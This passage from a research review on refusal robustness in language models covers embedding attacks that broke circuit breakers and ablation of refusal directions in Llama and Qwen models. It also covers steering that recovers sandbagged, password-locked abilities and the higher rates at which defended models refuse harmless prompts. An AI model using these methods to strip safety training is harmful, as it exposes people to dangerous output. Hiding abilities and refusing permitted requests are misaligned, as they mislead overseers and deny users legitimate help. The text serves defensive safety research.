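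The results are very different for direct changes to the embeddings. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) made a few simple changes to an existing method for optimizing embeddings, and the attack succeeded on 100% of requests. This contradicts Zou and colleagues, who had reported high robustness to such attacks. But the perturbations could be any length, and a typical transformer can't refuse at every possible input vector, as the previous section explained. The result therefore shows that the original test was too weak, but not that the robust radius is small.

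A fixed perturbation may be much less effective than one optimized for each input. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) studied models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. A fixed change to the activations recovered 99% of the hidden performance in an ordinary model, but none in one with circuit breakers. The paper limits its conclusion to fixed changes because optimizing the embeddings for each input is a stronger method. The experiment tested hidden abilities rather than refusal, but it shows how a defence can look nearly perfect or useless depending on how the tester chooses the perturbation.

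### Training with the refusal direction removed

The most carefully controlled experiments used a small model. In *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in several ways. They then removed directions from each version's activations one at a time, recomputing the best direction to remove each time, and counted how many removals it took for the refusal rate on harmful prompts to fall clearly below 30%.

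One method, mean matching, brings the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts closer together. Training combined it with distillation, which keeps the model's next-token probabilities close to those of the original. The trained model fell below the threshold after 11 removals, compared with 4 for the original. Fine-tuning or distillation alone raised the number only to 5, so extra training doesn't explain the gain.

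However, this test used directions only from the first 80% of the layers. When Merchan and colleagues allowed directions from every layer, the trained model fell below the threshold after 3 removals, while the original had not done so after 20. Two of the three directions came from layers excluded from the first test, which is better evidence of a moving weak point than the LAPT results. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the training didn't help even in the restricted test, where the number of removals needed fell from 2 to 1.

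Merchan and colleagues also tested refusal feature adversarial training, which removes the current refusal direction during half of the training steps on harmful prompts while the model learns to refuse. It is a form of latent adversarial training that computes the perturbation with a formula instead of searching for it. This training did protect against a disturbance not seen in training. When the researchers used gradients to find the 16 most damaging directions to remove, the trained model still refused 75.8% of harmful prompts, compared with 26.8% for the original. However, with no disturbance, the trained model refused 23.8% of harmless prompts, up from 7.8% for the original.

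Another experiment separated the effects of the training's components. All four versions in the table used the same fine-tuning data and number of steps, and each was trained once.

| Added to fine-tuning | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Harmful refused after one removal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100.0% | 15.6% | 98.0% | 45.9% |
| Distillation | 98.0% | 18.2% | 50.0% | 46.3% |
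| Removal of refusal directions | 100.0% | 27.2% | 87.8% | 45.4% |
| Both | 97.0% | 1.6% | 77.6% | 42.2% |

Fine-tuning alone produced the model that was hardest to disrupt in this test. Adding training with the direction removed lowered the rate by about 10 points, to the 87.8% in the third row, which would look like a success without the first row for comparison. With distillation, the same training raised the rate by almost 28 points. Merchan and colleagues computed a separate direction for each version, so the disturbances weren't identical, but the results still show how much the apparent benefit depends on the control. Only the version with both additions met their targets for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, and its MMLU score was 3.7 points lower than the original model's.
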